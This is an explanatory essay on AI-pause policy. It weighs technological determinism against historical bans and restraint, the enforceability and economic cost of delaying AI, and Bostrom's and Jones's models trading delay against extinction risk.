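At the rate for AD 1 to 1500, a farmer who lived to seventy would have seen technique improve by 1.4 percent in her lifetime. One bad harvest would have affected her far more, and she would have had no reason to think the world was progressing.

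## Would technology advance whatever people decided?

Technology could have advanced slowly for most of history and still followed a course that nobody could change. Technological determinism is the view that physical constraints and economic incentives, rather than human choices, mostly determine that course. Barnett and colleagues defend a strong version of it. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can slow but can't keep from reaching the valley floor. On their view, people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose now. They conclude that the only real choice about AI that can do whole jobs is whether to build it or wait for somebody else to. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial stake in that conclusion. As evidence, they cite discoveries that several people made independently, similar techniques in isolated civilisations,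 and bans that failed.

### Multiple discovery

In 1937, Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of people independently making the same discovery or invention in 1922, and Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. Merton concluded that multiple discovery was the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation. But we can't tell from these lists how often a feasible invention is made by more than one person, because they leave out the inventions that only one person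 made and the feasible ones that nobody made.

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared inventors to blindfolded people reaching for apples on a tree. Several hands land on some apples, one hand on others and none on the rest. If each possible invention has an average of λ independent finders in a given period, and chance alone decides who finds what, the share of inventions that nobody finds in that period is e^(−λ).

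| Average number of finders (λ) | Found by nobody | Found once | Found more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |

Price found that Merton's counts of double, triple and quadruple discoveries roughly fitted a λ of 1. At that value, of every 100 possible inventions, 37 would go unmade in the period and 63 would be made, 26 of them (about 42 percent) as multiples. If half the searchers gave up, 61 would go unmade. The model is too simple, because people crowd towards problems that look important. AI is one of the most crowded fields there has ever been, so λ for a major advance in AI is probably well above 1. But λ depends on how many people are searching, and governments and companies can change that number.

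In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are concentrating on the problem. Hall and Héroult, the two inventors of the aluminium process, were both looking for a cheap way to make a metal they knew would sell. Their case doesn't show that cheap aluminium would have arrived when it did if nobody had been looking for it, and an AI pause is meant to stop people from looking for advances in AI.

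Barnett and colleagues also cite GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the sales of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train it existed by about 2020. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the field got that far early because people made unusual choices. Google published the design behind modern language models, though keeping it secret might have earned more money. Donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, without expecting a return. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, since several other groups were building language models. Drago also has a commercial interest, because his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to assist individuals rather than replace them.

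### The Aztec comparison

Barnett and colleagues write that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years and yet resembled it. Both had irrigated farming, cities on street grids, dyed cotton cloth, currency, tax officials and the number zero.

Spain did not invent all of this independently. Zero came to it from India through Arab mathematicians, and cotton came from the Islamic world. The comparison still works if it sets the Americas against Europe, Asia and Africa as a whole, but then it covers only two cases.

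It also leaves out large differences. Aztec smiths worked gold, copper and some bronze but never smelted iron. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures, often described as toys, but not on carts. The dates below are approximate, and archaeologists still revise them.

| Technique | Europe, Asia and Africa | Mexico and Central America |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled transport | 3500 BC | None before the Spanish |
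| Writing | 3200 BC | 900 to 500 BC |
| Bronze | 3000 BC | AD 1200 |
| Iron smelting in regular use | 1200 BC | None before the Spanish |

Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years later than in the Old World, and bronze about four thousand years later. A fifty-year pause would be too short to notice in gaps that long. The comparison somewhat supports the idea that useful techniques eventually appear in separate places, but not that they appear on a predictable schedule.

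Even the order in which societies developed technologies varied. The Maya and their neighbours were using zero more than a thousand years before anyone in Mexico made bronze, while in the Old World, bronze came about three thousand years before zero. The Incas governed millions of people without writing, using knotted cords to keep records.

Historians usually explain the missing carts by the lack of horses and oxen. Drago answers that handcarts and wheelbarrows don't need an animal, and that the Maya built a nearly straight causeway more than sixty miles long. He adds that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry packs. Mountains and forest probably explain part of this, since many Inca roads had stairs. But Europeans had wheels for more than four thousand years before they adopted the wheelbarrow, in about the twelfth century, so having the parts of an invention didn't guarantee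 that people would put them together.

Barnett and colleagues compare technology with evolution, in which vertebrates and octopuses independently developed similar eyes. Drago replies that evolution also produced eight-eyed spiders and many other body plans that work well enough. Physics limits which designs work, but it often allows more than one.

### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful claim, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and other works. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided that efforts to develop science and technology do not cease. Bostrom's own wording is a little weaker, because it covers only important basic capabilities and requires that these efforts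 do not "effectively" cease.

The conjecture has no dates and no fixed order, so the Aztecs are not a counterexample. But it is also hard to use as an argument against a pause. If "efforts" means efforts in general, the conjecture implies that a world that banned AI but continued other research would eventually get AI, perhaps after ten thousand years. If it means efforts in a particular field, then a ban that stopped AI research would mean the condition was no longer met, and the conjecture would predict nothing about AI. Either way, it doesn't settle whether a pause of ten or fifty years could hold.

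*Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist's reply to the Mechanize essay, accepts that the end point may be fixed but denies that this settles much. Most water runs downhill, it notes, yet some has sat in ice for over a million years. It also cites the Amish, who have kept their way of life against strong economic pressure, and the break-up of the British Empire. Britain was bound to lose America, Canada, Australia and India eventually, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The author doesn't favour a unilateral American pause, and worries about people who will die because useful technology comes late. But the author argues that speeding AI up leaves less time to prepare for it, and that people who do so should defend that choice rather than call it inevitable.

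Barnett and colleagues want to hasten automation, which partly concedes that people can affect when it arrives. If a few engineers at Mechanize can speed it up enough to matter, other people can presumably delay it as much. Drago goes further and compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to help bring it about. That comparison is a little unfair, because someone can consistently believe something is inevitable and want it sooner.

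Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for decades before either could compete with coal, and production at scale then made them cheap. Renewables now supply about a third of the world's electricity, not nearly half, as he claims. Subsidies changed which source of power became cheap first, and so which technologies people developed further, which counts against the idea that technologies develop in a fixed order. It is weaker evidence that governments can make people do without a technology, because a ban has to stop people from doing something rather than pay them to do it.

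### Bans that failed

Barnett and colleagues cite four failed attempts to restrict technology. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a government back door, but gave up within about five years. Several countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them.

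The printing case is the weakest. The monarchs wanted to control what people printed and never tried to abolish presses, and in Spain and Italy they did keep Protestantism out.

In all four cases the technology already existed, and governments were trying to stop its spread rather than its development. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, argues that development is much easier to stop. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which need capital, skilled people and customers. If regulation destroys one of these clusters, it doesn't usually reappear in another country. Copying a finished design takes far fewer resources. The argument supports an early pause better than a late one. Companies have already built and published a good deal of AI, and anyone can copy a trained model as a file.

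Governments have also sometimes kept an existing technology to themselves for a long time. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, according to tradition on pain of death, even though foreigners would have paid enormous sums for it. The secret did eventually get out, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but the Byzantine Empire didn't obtain silkworm eggs until about 552.

### Bans that held

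The English law against gig mills is the clearest old example of a successful ban on a commercially useful machine. Cloth finishers raised the nap by hand with the prickly heads of teasel plants, and they fiercely opposed the gig mill, which did the job with a powered roller. Mokyr finds traces of the machine in the seventeenth century under the name "mozing mill", and clothiers in parts of Gloucestershire seem to have used it before the law changed. Still, the ban lasted from 1551 to 1809, and the authorities enforced it for most of that time.

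Nuclear power in the United States is a more recent example. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s, and no American reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023. Nobody banned it, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety rules multiplied construction costs by ten. Another cause was that electricity demand grew much more slowly after 1973 than utilities had expected.

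Many countries ban human cloning, and no one is known to have done it, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later. In the related field of genetic modification, a Chinese researcher announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

Barnett and colleagues reply that countries lost little by restricting nuclear power, because substitutes such as coal and gas worked about as well for nearly the same price. A country that cloned people would gain nothing for a long time, because a clone takes decades to grow up. Cloning has also been feasible for only about one human generation, and they think we can't learn much from so short a period about technologies with quick rewards. Their considered claim is that bans fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

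### Can anyone test that explanation?

Drago points out that the essay's claim narrows. It starts as the claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the prerequisites exist, but later becomes the claim that only those with an overwhelming advantage are certain to arrive. He calls the resulting claim unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up can't have been very important.

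He is right about the essay as it stands, since Barnett and colleagues don't say how large or how quick an advantage has to be. The gig mill illustrates the problem. It offered an immediate saving in England's most important export industry, so it seems like a counterexample, but a defender could reply that raising the nap was one step among many and that hand labour could substitute for the machine. However, hand labour can substitute for almost every machine, including the AI systems that Mechanize wants to build.

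Restricting a technology can also reduce its advantage. American reactors were getting cheaper with each doubling of total capacity until about 1970, as solar panels have since. AI Impacts argues that once regulation and public opposition reduced construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely. If so, coal and gas looked like good substitutes in 2000 partly because people had restricted nuclear power in the 1970s. Measuring the advantage after the restrictions would then underestimate what the technology could have been worth.

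A fair test would estimate the gain from a technology before looking at whether people pursued it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* attempts something like this by collecting cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. One case is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by, for instance, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. Researchers rarely wrote about it until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, after which the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in about two years.

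Another case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks such trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but drug companies didn't run them.

These gains are large, but AI Impacts admits it is unclear who could have captured them. A cooler climate benefits everyone, so no company can charge for it, and Pfizer would have earned little extra by selling its vaccine a month earlier. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own examples, and expects the gains from AI to be easier to capture. So far, then, the cases don't refute Barnett and colleagues.

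Nuclear weapons are a harder case for them, because they chose these weapons as the true test of a technology with no substitute. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many more could build them. Most of the countries that started or considered a programme gave it up, and South Africa dismantled bombs it had already built. So some governments will forgo even an overwhelming military advantage, though American protection made this easier for some of them. But this supports a worldwide AI pause less than it seems to, because one defector could be enough to end a pause, whereas non-proliferation still succeeds if thirty countries give up the bomb and a thirty-first builds it.

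These objections narrow the determinist argument from a claim that civilisation follows a fixed course to a prediction about incentives. When many capable groups want the same technology and each could profit from it quickly, one group's refusal will change little, and a ban needs wide and lasting support. AI probably fits this description better than nuclear power or cloning did. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a pause, but laws and treaties can change incentives.

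### Technologies nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people may also underestimate how often restraint works, because an unbuilt technology leaves little trace. Arms races and failed treaties are famous, but weapons that were never built get only brief mentions, and later readers tend to assume that they would never have worked.

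His long list includes the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. The Americans gave up nuclear-powered aircraft and, after a treaty, the weather modification they had tried in Vietnam. A Soviet committee stopped an early computer network that might have become something like the internet. In the early 1990s, the American military research agency DARPA closed a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

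Not every item on Maas's list is a case of restraint. He includes the flying shuttle, which nobody had held back, although people had been weaving for about five thousand years before John Kay introduced it in 1733. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for a long time because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also lists a 250-year firearms ban in Tokugawa Japan, but lords, samurai and farmers there all kept guns. Governments would probably have dropped some of the weapons on the list even without moral qualms, because they were expensive and of doubtful use.

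Maas accepts much of this. He says that in many cases the apparent reason was cost, redundancy or infighting, and that concern about risk or treaty obligations decided only a few. But the other cases still count against determinism, because bureaucratic infighting is neither a law of physics nor an economic incentive. The flying shuttle and the sawmill do too, since both were useful and feasible long before anyone in England adopted them.

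He is cautious about whether AI can be restrained. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and had no profitable uses along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each improvement as they make it. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a reply to the claim that campaigns for a moratorium are bound to fail, is more hopeful. It argues that countries have resisted powerful commercial and military incentives several times, and that protesters influenced some of those decisions.

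### Would a lasting pause need a world government?

Two years before the Mechanize essay, Barnett took the prospect of a long AI pause much more seriously. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that laws would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He used American nuclear power as a model of how this might happen, through rules so strict that they amount to a ban. The later essay dismisses nuclear power as a poor guide. It does allow for delay, which makes the two positions just compatible, but a delay of more than ten years would give many supporters of a pause most of what they want.

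Barnett observed that moratoria tend either to end quickly or to become lasting law. The voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research in 1974 ended quickly, as did the American pause in 2014 on funding for some research into more dangerous viruses. Other moratoria lasted. The nuclear powers suspended tests in 1958, and in 1963 three of them signed a treaty banning tests above ground. Germany's nuclear moratorium of 2011 was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett expected an AI pause to go the same way.

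He then argued that a very long pause would probably require a world government, because any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich. Countries can't even agree to get rid of tax havens, where the gains from cheating are far smaller.

Falling costs would make a ban harder to enforce every year. By one estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds. Multiplying the two gives 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023, so Barnett thought that training a human-level AI might eventually cost no more than that. If a ban made computing eleven times as expensive, and prices then halved every two to three years, as they roughly have since 1945, about three and a half halvings would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. In computer vision, by one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing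 needed for a given result every nine months. At that rate, they would cancel the increase in less than three years.

On these assumptions, anyone with a modest budget could eventually train dangerous AI, and only close surveillance of everybody could prevent it. Barnett agreed that even a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe, but he didn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough. He preferred compulsory insurance for AI companies and licences for powerful systems.

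The calculation has two weak points. Nobody knows how to train a machine as efficiently as a brain learns, and GPT-4 probably took about twenty times as much computing without matching a person at everything. The halving times also come from decades in which companies freely developed chips and software and spent more and more on both. AI Impacts expects progress in algorithms to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere. If so, falling prices would take much more than ten years to undo a ban.

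Heninger's article replies directly to Barnett and others who expect disaster or tyranny without AI. He points out that no American nuclear plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023, yet the rest of the economy kept growing while that one industry stagnated. Someone told in 1978 about the coming gap might have guessed that a nuclear war or an Orwellian state would cause it. He thinks existing institutions could restrict AI in a similarly dull way, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the data centres are large and expensive. The United States also already pursues people who break its laws from abroad.

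Barnett's own list supports Heninger here. The ban on above-ground nuclear tests has lasted since 1963 without a world government. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, but France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980. However, a nuclear test is much easier to detect than a training run and benefits a country less.

A different objection, from a reader of Barnett's essay, is that governments and voters would almost certainly drop a pause before they accepted a police state, so campaigning for a pause hardly makes tyranny more likely. This answers the fear of tyranny, but only by conceding that a pause might not last. Other critics of determinism argue that countries can get better at coordinating, perhaps with help from AI. That may be true, but if the improvement takes a century, it will come too late for a decision about AI in the next few decades.

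A pause might also change how people pursue AI without stopping them. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* quotes the view that developers now know advanced AI is feasible in principle, so many would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones chosen to escape notice. The current approach would slow down a lot, but its replacement could be harder to regulate than a few enormous data centres.

Heninger and Barnett disagree less about the next fifty years than their titles suggest. Most of Heninger's historical cases lasted about that long, and he reports Barnett's view that ordinary regulation might stop AI for fifty years but not for a thousand. Heninger doubts that a police state could stop it for a thousand years either, because each generation would have to persuade the next that the ban was worth keeping, and surveillance could not preserve the ban if even the elite stopped believing in it.

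## What did stagnation cost, and how should the cost of delaying AI be counted?

Stagnation harmed medieval societies in a quite different way than it would harm people today. In a Malthusian economy like theirs, worse technology reduces the population more than it reduces living standards. Yet opponents of an AI pause often use past stagnation as a guide to the harm a pause would do.

Under the wage formula, the population at a given wage is proportional to A^(1/α), where A is productivity and α is land's share of income. If land's share is a third, 10 percent lower productivity means 27 percent fewer people at the same wage, since 0.9³ is about 0.73. A land share of a quarter gives 34 percent fewer, and the weight of 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues prefer for England gives 18 percent fewer.

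A society that loses a technique ends up in the same position as one that never invents it, but different people bear the losses. When a technique is lost, wages drop at once and the population shrinks over the next century or more, partly because more children die. If the society never invents it, no one's wage falls, and the missing 27 percent of the population are people who never exist.

Whether their absence is a loss is an ethical question that wage records can't settle. Total utilitarians add up the well-being of everybody who ever lives, so they would count a loss of 27 percent if the missing people's lives would have been as good as everyone else's. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists or will exist anyway, so the missing invention did little harm. A smaller population may also have slowed later progress. If Kremer is right that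 the number of new ideas is proportional to population, a population 27 percent smaller would produce 27 percent fewer new ideas.

### Health after the fall of Rome

The end of the western Roman Empire is a rough test of the Malthusian prediction, because technology and population both declined. Koepke and Baten found that Europeans were taller in the fifth and sixth centuries than under the empire. This fits *Health and Wealth in the Roman Empire* (2019), a later study of about 10,000 skeletons by Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk. They found that long bones got shorter in the last two centuries BC and slowly began to lengthen again from the second century AD. People tended to be shorter when the population was larger.

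They were also shorter when wages and diets seem to have been better, which is harder to explain. Crowded towns and the busy trade routes that brought Roman farmers good pots may have spread infections, and children who are often ill grow less.

Height is an incomplete measure of welfare, though. Many Romans cremated their dead until the second century, so the early skeletons may not be typical. Taller people also moved in from the north as the empire broke up. The average height of the survivors leaves out everyone who died in the wars and plagues that had reduced the population. The evidence suggests that living in a simpler economy was not bad for people's bodies, but it doesn't suggest that they benefited from living through the collapse.

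### What a stop costs once incomes grow

In an economy with sustained growth, a halt reduces future incomes rather than population. At 1.5 percent a year, incomes rise about 4.4-fold in a century, so a century without growth would leave them at less than a quarter of what they would have been. A ten-year halt would leave them about 14 percent lower than without the halt.

If growth then resumed at its old rate, everyone would remain ten years behind permanently. People in 2100 would have the incomes, and roughly the medicine, that they could have had in 2090. The loss would be modest for most people, but not for someone who died in 2095 of a disease that doctors could otherwise have cured by then.

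These figures assume that all growth stops and that nobody makes up the lost ground. Both assumptions matter a great deal for AI.

### Do stopped technologies catch up?

A technology might return to its old trend after a pause because the things it depends on kept improving. For AI, the main concern is computer chips. If chips improved as usual during a five-year ban, developers could train much larger systems as soon as it ended, and capabilities might jump. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. It would reduce the economic cost of a pause but could make the pause worse for safety, because researchers and governments would have less time to get used to each new generation of systems. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* adds that governments might foresee the jump and be afraid to end the pause.

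A researcher searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where progress followed a clear trend, paused, and then moved unusually fast back towards the trend. Most of the graphs came from a database of 135 technologies that usually records costs and quantities produced, and the rest came from 21 case studies of progress in particular fields. A case counted only if both something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, caused the pause and better inputs caused the catch-up.

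Only the land speed record came close. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Drivers set a new record in 1947, but there was little further progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get the engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the pre-war trend before progress paused again. Few people had much money to spend on the record, so if the technology had been more valuable, they might have adopted jet engines sooner and there might have been no jump.

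The capacity of optical cables fits the expected pattern better, because it paused and then rapidly returned to trend. But the delay came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cable needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and found another.

Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, could have been a good test. American industry improved a great deal in those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so prices might have dropped sharply when the ban ended. The researcher found no comparable price data. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sharp drop in price, but the Depression had also left them with less money for drink.

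The search therefore gives some reason to doubt that pauses normally cause a jump. It is weak evidence that AI progress wouldn't jump after a pause, because governments rarely ban a technology completely and then lift the ban completely, and because many of the graphs had no clear trend.

Jumps would plausibly be rare for several reasons. Investors and students move to other fields during a ban and may not return. Governments tend to replace bans with strict rules, as scientists did when they ended the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975. Makers of inputs also lose customers. AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a worldwide AI pause would probably slow progress in chips too, whereas jet engine makers didn't need racing drivers as customers. A country that stopped alone could still catch up by copying others, as Japan did with rifles.

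### Is AI one industry or all of them?

The cost of stopping a technology also depends on what share of economic growth comes from it. Suppose a government stops one industry for a century, and incomes would otherwise grow by 1.5 percent a year.

| Share of growth from the stopped industry | Income after a century, compared with no stop |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% lower |
| 50% | 52% lower |
| 90% | 74% lower |
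| 100% | 77% lower |

Barnett compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880 because he expects AI to end up near the bottom of this table. Simple economic growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make growth at least ten times as fast. Supporters of a pause often say they favour technology in general and make a single exception for AI. Barnett thinks this will become less convincing as AI accounts for more of the world's growth.

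If he is right about the growth rate, even short delays are expensive. Twelve years of growth at 1.5 percent a year instead of 15 would leave people about 4.5 times poorer than they could have been. That is slightly worse than a century of no growth instead of 1.5 percent a year.

Critics reply that regulation has stopped single industries, such as American nuclear power, while the rest of the economy kept growing. They suspect that people who work near AI companies overrate AI, much as people in Detroit in 1950 probably overrated cars compared with other new technologies. Fields such as fusion and spaceflight could still progress even if AI were delayed. The critics' argument describes the past half-century well, but it doesn't answer Barnett's claim about the future. Nuclear power was one way of making electricity and wasn't expected to produce new inventions, as AI is. Barnett's claim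 is also uncertain, because it depends on a growth rate that no large economy has ever sustained.

The electricity comparison can also support a less alarming conclusion about delay. American factories got much of their productivity gain from electric motors only in the 1920s, after they had rearranged their buildings and machines. People would have lost little at first from a ten-year pause starting in 1880, though it might have delayed the gains of the 1920s by up to ten years.

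The slow spread of electricity matters because most proposed pauses would let companies keep using the AI they already have while stopping them from building more capable AI. One of Barnett's readers argued that growth would rise well above 5 percent a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, as companies built robots around it. Barnett doubted this because the best-known proposals would limit the supply of chips, which robot makers also need, partly to train robots in computer simulations. So the cost of a pause depends heavily on how a government enforces it. A cap on the largest training runs would restrict robot makers less than a general shortage of chips.

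### Can innovation be too fast?

The estimates so far measure the loss relative to the pace companies would choose for themselves, which isn't necessarily the best pace. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the Nobel prize with Mokyr, showed in a 1992 model that a free market can innovate too slowly or too fast.

Innovation can be too slow because inventors don't receive the full value of their work. A company loses its profits when a rival brings out something better, but the rival builds on what the company learned, so society keeps the benefit. This is an argument for subsidising research.

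Technological development can be too fast because a slightly better product may capture all the profits of the old one. Suppose a company earns £100 million a year from the best product on the market. A rival could spend the equivalent of £60 million a year on a version worth only £10 million a year more to customers. The rival would gain £40 million a year, but society would pay £60 million a year for a £10 million improvement. The Nobel Prize committee's paper concludes that technological development can be too rapid and growth too high.

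AI companies that release slightly better models to win each other's customers may fit this description. But other people build on their research, and the theory doesn't settle which effect is larger in AI. The committee suggests that growth has slowed in recent decades partly because some companies have become too dominant, so a pause that protected the current leaders from competition could do lasting economic harm. The model also covers only wasted effort and lost profits, while most supporters of a pause worry about catastrophe.

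### Delay against extinction

The best-known argument for accepting delay in exchange for safety begins with an enormous estimate of the loss from delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagines that humanity will eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which he estimates contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live at a time. Each second of delay then loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

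For a total utilitarian, the potential loss of those lives is a stronger reason to prevent extinction than to develop technology quickly, because humanity gets none of them if it dies out first. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would give up 1 percent of that time. Raising the chance of surviving to use them by one percentage point is worth at least as much, so Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years for that increase. By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by about one in a hundred million.

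In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett identifies four assumptions behind this conclusion and finds none of them overwhelmingly compelling:

- Two galaxies full of people are twice as good as one.
- It would not matter morally if different people painlessly replaced everyone alive today.
- A delay would not change how good the eventual civilisation is.
- Well-being in the distant future counts as much as well-being now.

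The last assumption affects the numbers most. If we give well-being 1 percent less weight for each year we wait for it, raising the chance of survival from 50 to 51 percent would justify a delay of about two years instead of 10 million. A ten-year pause would then have to raise the chance by about five percentage points, which is demanding but not absurd. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it treats a person's suffering as less important based only on when that person lives.

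Barnett objects most directly to the assumption that delay changes nothing. If human values are so fragile that a slightly wrong AI would ruin the future, he argues, a million years of cultural and biological change could ruin it too. This is a good objection to a million-year delay, but a weaker one to a delay of ten or twenty years. Barnett thinks shorter periods can also have lasting effects, especially if a government has to watch everybody to enforce the pause. He cites East Germans, who are still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians decades after reunification.

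The two sides disagree more deeply about whose interests count. Barnett wants to give substantial weight to people alive now, who would miss the cures and wealth that a delay postpones. Bostrom had already accepted in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance safety against speed, because people alive now might die of old age while waiting.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

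Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts numbers on the trade-off. This is Charles Jones, the economist who modelled the Industrial Revolution. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year that people use it, but also carries a chance δ of killing everyone in each of those years. It is worth using for another year as long as

δ × v ≤ 10%

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and the average person consumes about $40,000 worth of goods and services a year, so v is about 6. If δ is 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent and people should stop at once. If δ is 1 percent, it is only 6 percent and they should continue until they are so rich that v reaches 10.

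How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, an assumption economists call log utility, people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. Jones says he made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

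In his second model, society either adopts AI and faces a one-time risk of immediate extinction, rather than a yearly one, or never adopts it. The table gives the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and a life expectancy of 100 years.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
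|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the one before | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the one before | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the one before | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower rows, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth is worth little risk. Longer life is worth much more risk, because an AI catastrophe and an ordinary death both take away years of life. People would accept roughly a one-in-four risk of extinction to halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

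In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI brings wealth but not longer life, more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk with infinite consumption rises above 90 percent, because future generations live longer too. This strange recommendation arises partly because the model includes only two options, AI now or never. A supporter of a pause would want to wait and have both the longer lives and the lower risk. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. He also notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people think extinction is worse.

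Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses. The corrected results support a pause in some cases, so whether such a model favors pausing can depend on details that few readers would check.

Besides pausing, society can reduce AI's existential risk by spending money on safety. Valuing a life at $10 million implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. On that basis, Jones (2025) finds in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he tries, even if future generations are given no weight.

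### When should people launch superintelligence?

Bostrom (2026) returns to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, from the point of view of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 years by cutting everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

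The 97 percent figure doesn't mean that such a gamble would be acceptable. Bostrom points out that few people would take even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. His more useful models estimate how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with and without a 3 percent annual discount on future life.

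| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 20% risk at the start | 20% risk, discounted | 50% risk at the start | 50% risk, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

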